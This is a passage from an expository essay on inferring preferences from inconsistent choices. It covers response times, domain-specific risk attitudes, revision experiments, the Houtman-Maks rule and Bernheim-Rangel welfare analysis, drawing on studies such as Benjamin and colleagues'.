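Let D be the utility of x minus the utility of y at the moment of choice, including any noise. The person picks x if D is positive and y if it is negative. Suppose they also decide faster when D is further from zero. If D follows a normal distribution, they pick x 69% of the time whether its mean is 1 and its standard deviation 2, or its mean is 5 and its standard deviation 10. But the values of D are five times as large in the second case, so the decisions are faster. If response time is inversely proportional to the size of D, the decisions take a fifth of the time.

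The same assumption about speed explains why response times can reveal the better option whatever the shape of the noise. Every time limit t corresponds to a size of difference, d. The person picks x within the limit when D is above d, and picks y within the limit when D is below −d. Now suppose that for every t, quick choices of x are at least as common as quick choices of y. Then

P(D > d) ≥ P(D < −d) for every d above zero.

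The mean of D is the area between these two curves,

∫ [P(D > d) − P(D < −d)] dd, from zero to infinity,

so it can't be negative, and x is at least as good as y on average.

In the first section's example, where x was usually slightly better but y was occasionally much better, the person's quickest choices would be of y, so the condition for x fails. The condition for y also fails, because the person chooses y less often. Response times would therefore give the analyst reason not to infer a preference for x.

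The method works only if quick answers come from strong preferences. When Agranov and Ortoleva asked a hard question three times in a row, students took a median of 7 seconds to answer the first time but only 2 seconds each time after, no longer than they took to repeat an obvious choice. They were probably carrying out a decision they had already made, perhaps to alternate between the options. A learner would wrongly infer strong preferences from these quick answers, so it should use only the response time from the first time a question appears.

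### Different attitudes in different situations

Two choices may conflict only because the analyst assumes that one attitude should govern both. Einav and colleagues compared employees' choices of health, drug, dental and two kinds of disability insurance with how they invested their pension savings. They found that a single attitude to risk rarely explained people's decisions across these six domains.

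Employees' inconsistent choices were not necessarily mistakes. Someone may want full cover for dental bills because they hate surprises, but take risks with a pension they won't need for 30 years. Others may have misjudged the risks or never revisited an old decision. An analyst who kept the largest consistent subset of choices would treat all these cases alike and discard the attitude that applied to fewer decisions.

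People sometimes defend their conflicting answers when they can see the conflict. In Benjamin and colleagues' experiment, students who decided to keep such answers said 57% of the time that the situations were different enough to justify it, and 25% of the time that some options were equally good.

### The argument for discarding contradictions

The revision experiments seem to support this argument:

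1. A choice is evidence of what someone values only if they would stand by it.
2. People would not stand by their contradictions.
3. An analyst may therefore discard the contradictory choices.

Whether someone stands by a choice plausibly matters. Someone who picks up the wrong box and puts it back after reading the label didn't want that box. Benjamin and colleagues argue more generally that a reconsidered choice is closer to what the person would choose after full deliberation and without errors of reasoning. They acknowledge that getting closer to those conditions might not always bring a person's choices closer to the ones they would make under them.

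But a choice that someone would take back can still be informative. If errors become rarer as the stakes rise, as in the Boltzmann-rational model, discarding them removes evidence of how strong each preference is.

People stand by some types of inconsistent choice more than others. Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects usually corrected reversals and cycles, but left nearly half of their violations of the independence axiom unchanged. In Agranov and Ortoleva's experiment, most people who switched answers when a question was repeated said they had done so deliberately. Averages also don't show what a particular person would do. People changed their choices to fit the rule in 79% of reversals, so an analyst who always assumed a correction would still be wrong about a fifth of the time.

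Even if everyone rejected every contradiction, the conclusion would not follow, because a person who agrees that they can't prefer both A to B and B to A has not said which choice was the mistake. The Houtman-Maks rule keeps the largest set of choices that are consistent with each other. This makes sense if correct choices outnumber errors, but rejecting a contradiction doesn't show that they do.

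When someone's choices form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, the rule also allows only the three rankings that contradict a single choice. If the person thought again and ranked the options A, C, B, the rule would have excluded that ranking because it contradicts two of their choices.

Benjamin and colleagues' second session provides some evidence on whether reconsidering leads people to a preference they had all along. If it does, a student's final choices in the two sessions should agree more often than the initial choices did. Agreement was 68.1% for initial choices and 72.2% for final choices, or 72.5% and 77.7% among students who saw the same amounts of money both times. The increase was statistically significant, and Benjamin and colleagues conclude that students were moving towards the same preferences. But more than a fifth of final choices still differed between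 sessions, even though most inconsistencies within each session had disappeared. An analyst could therefore have inferred noticeably different preferences from the same person's two sets of answers, though each set was nearly consistent.

When someone contradicts themselves, these results support asking again more than deleting one of the answers. A direct test of discarding would compare the choices people take back with the ones the Houtman-Maks rule removes.

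### Welfare without a hidden preference

Bernheim and Rangel's cautious rule ranks x above y only if the person never picks y when x is available, and it doesn't require the analyst to decide which choices were mistakes. The condition must hold in every *frame* that the analyst accepts as relevant. A frame is the set of circumstances that may affect a choice but don't change what the options are worth, such as their order on the page.

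The analyst may exclude a frame, but needs a reason other than the contradiction itself. Suppose someone picks A when A is listed first and B when B is listed first, so the rule doesn't rank A and B. If eye-tracking showed that the person read both options when B came first but never looked at B when A came first, the analyst could exclude the choice of A and rank B higher.

A revision experiment could provide a similar reason. Benjamin and colleagues cite Bernheim's later version of the framework, which defers to choices people make under conditions that help them process information. Revised choices could then replace the original ones, and the analyst could rank more options. The ranking would depend on whether the revision screen helped people think or just encouraged them to be consistent.

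Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that searching for consistent preferences beneath people's errors treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. They object that psychology gives no account of such an agent or how it would form preferences. Suppose a cafeteria customer takes cake when cake is at the front and fruit when fruit is at the front. The customer may have all the facts and reason perfectly, yet still want whichever dish catches their eye. Removing errors would not reveal which one they "really" prefer, because there might be no answer.

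Hausman (2016), whom Benjamin and colleagues cite, offers a partial defence. He argues that economists can attribute a consistent preference to someone without claiming that it already existed in their mind. The preference is an account of what matters most to the person, who can accept or dispute it. On this view, an analyst can discard some choices and propose a ranking, but needs to find out whether the person accepts it.

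Some people may not accept any ranking. When Benjamin and colleagues asked students to rank options that formed a cycle, the students declined in 160 of 591 cases. In 46% of these refusals, they said they didn't know which option they preferred, and in only 15% they said the options were equally good. A program that broke those cycles and returned a ranking would assign the students a preference they could not identify themselves.
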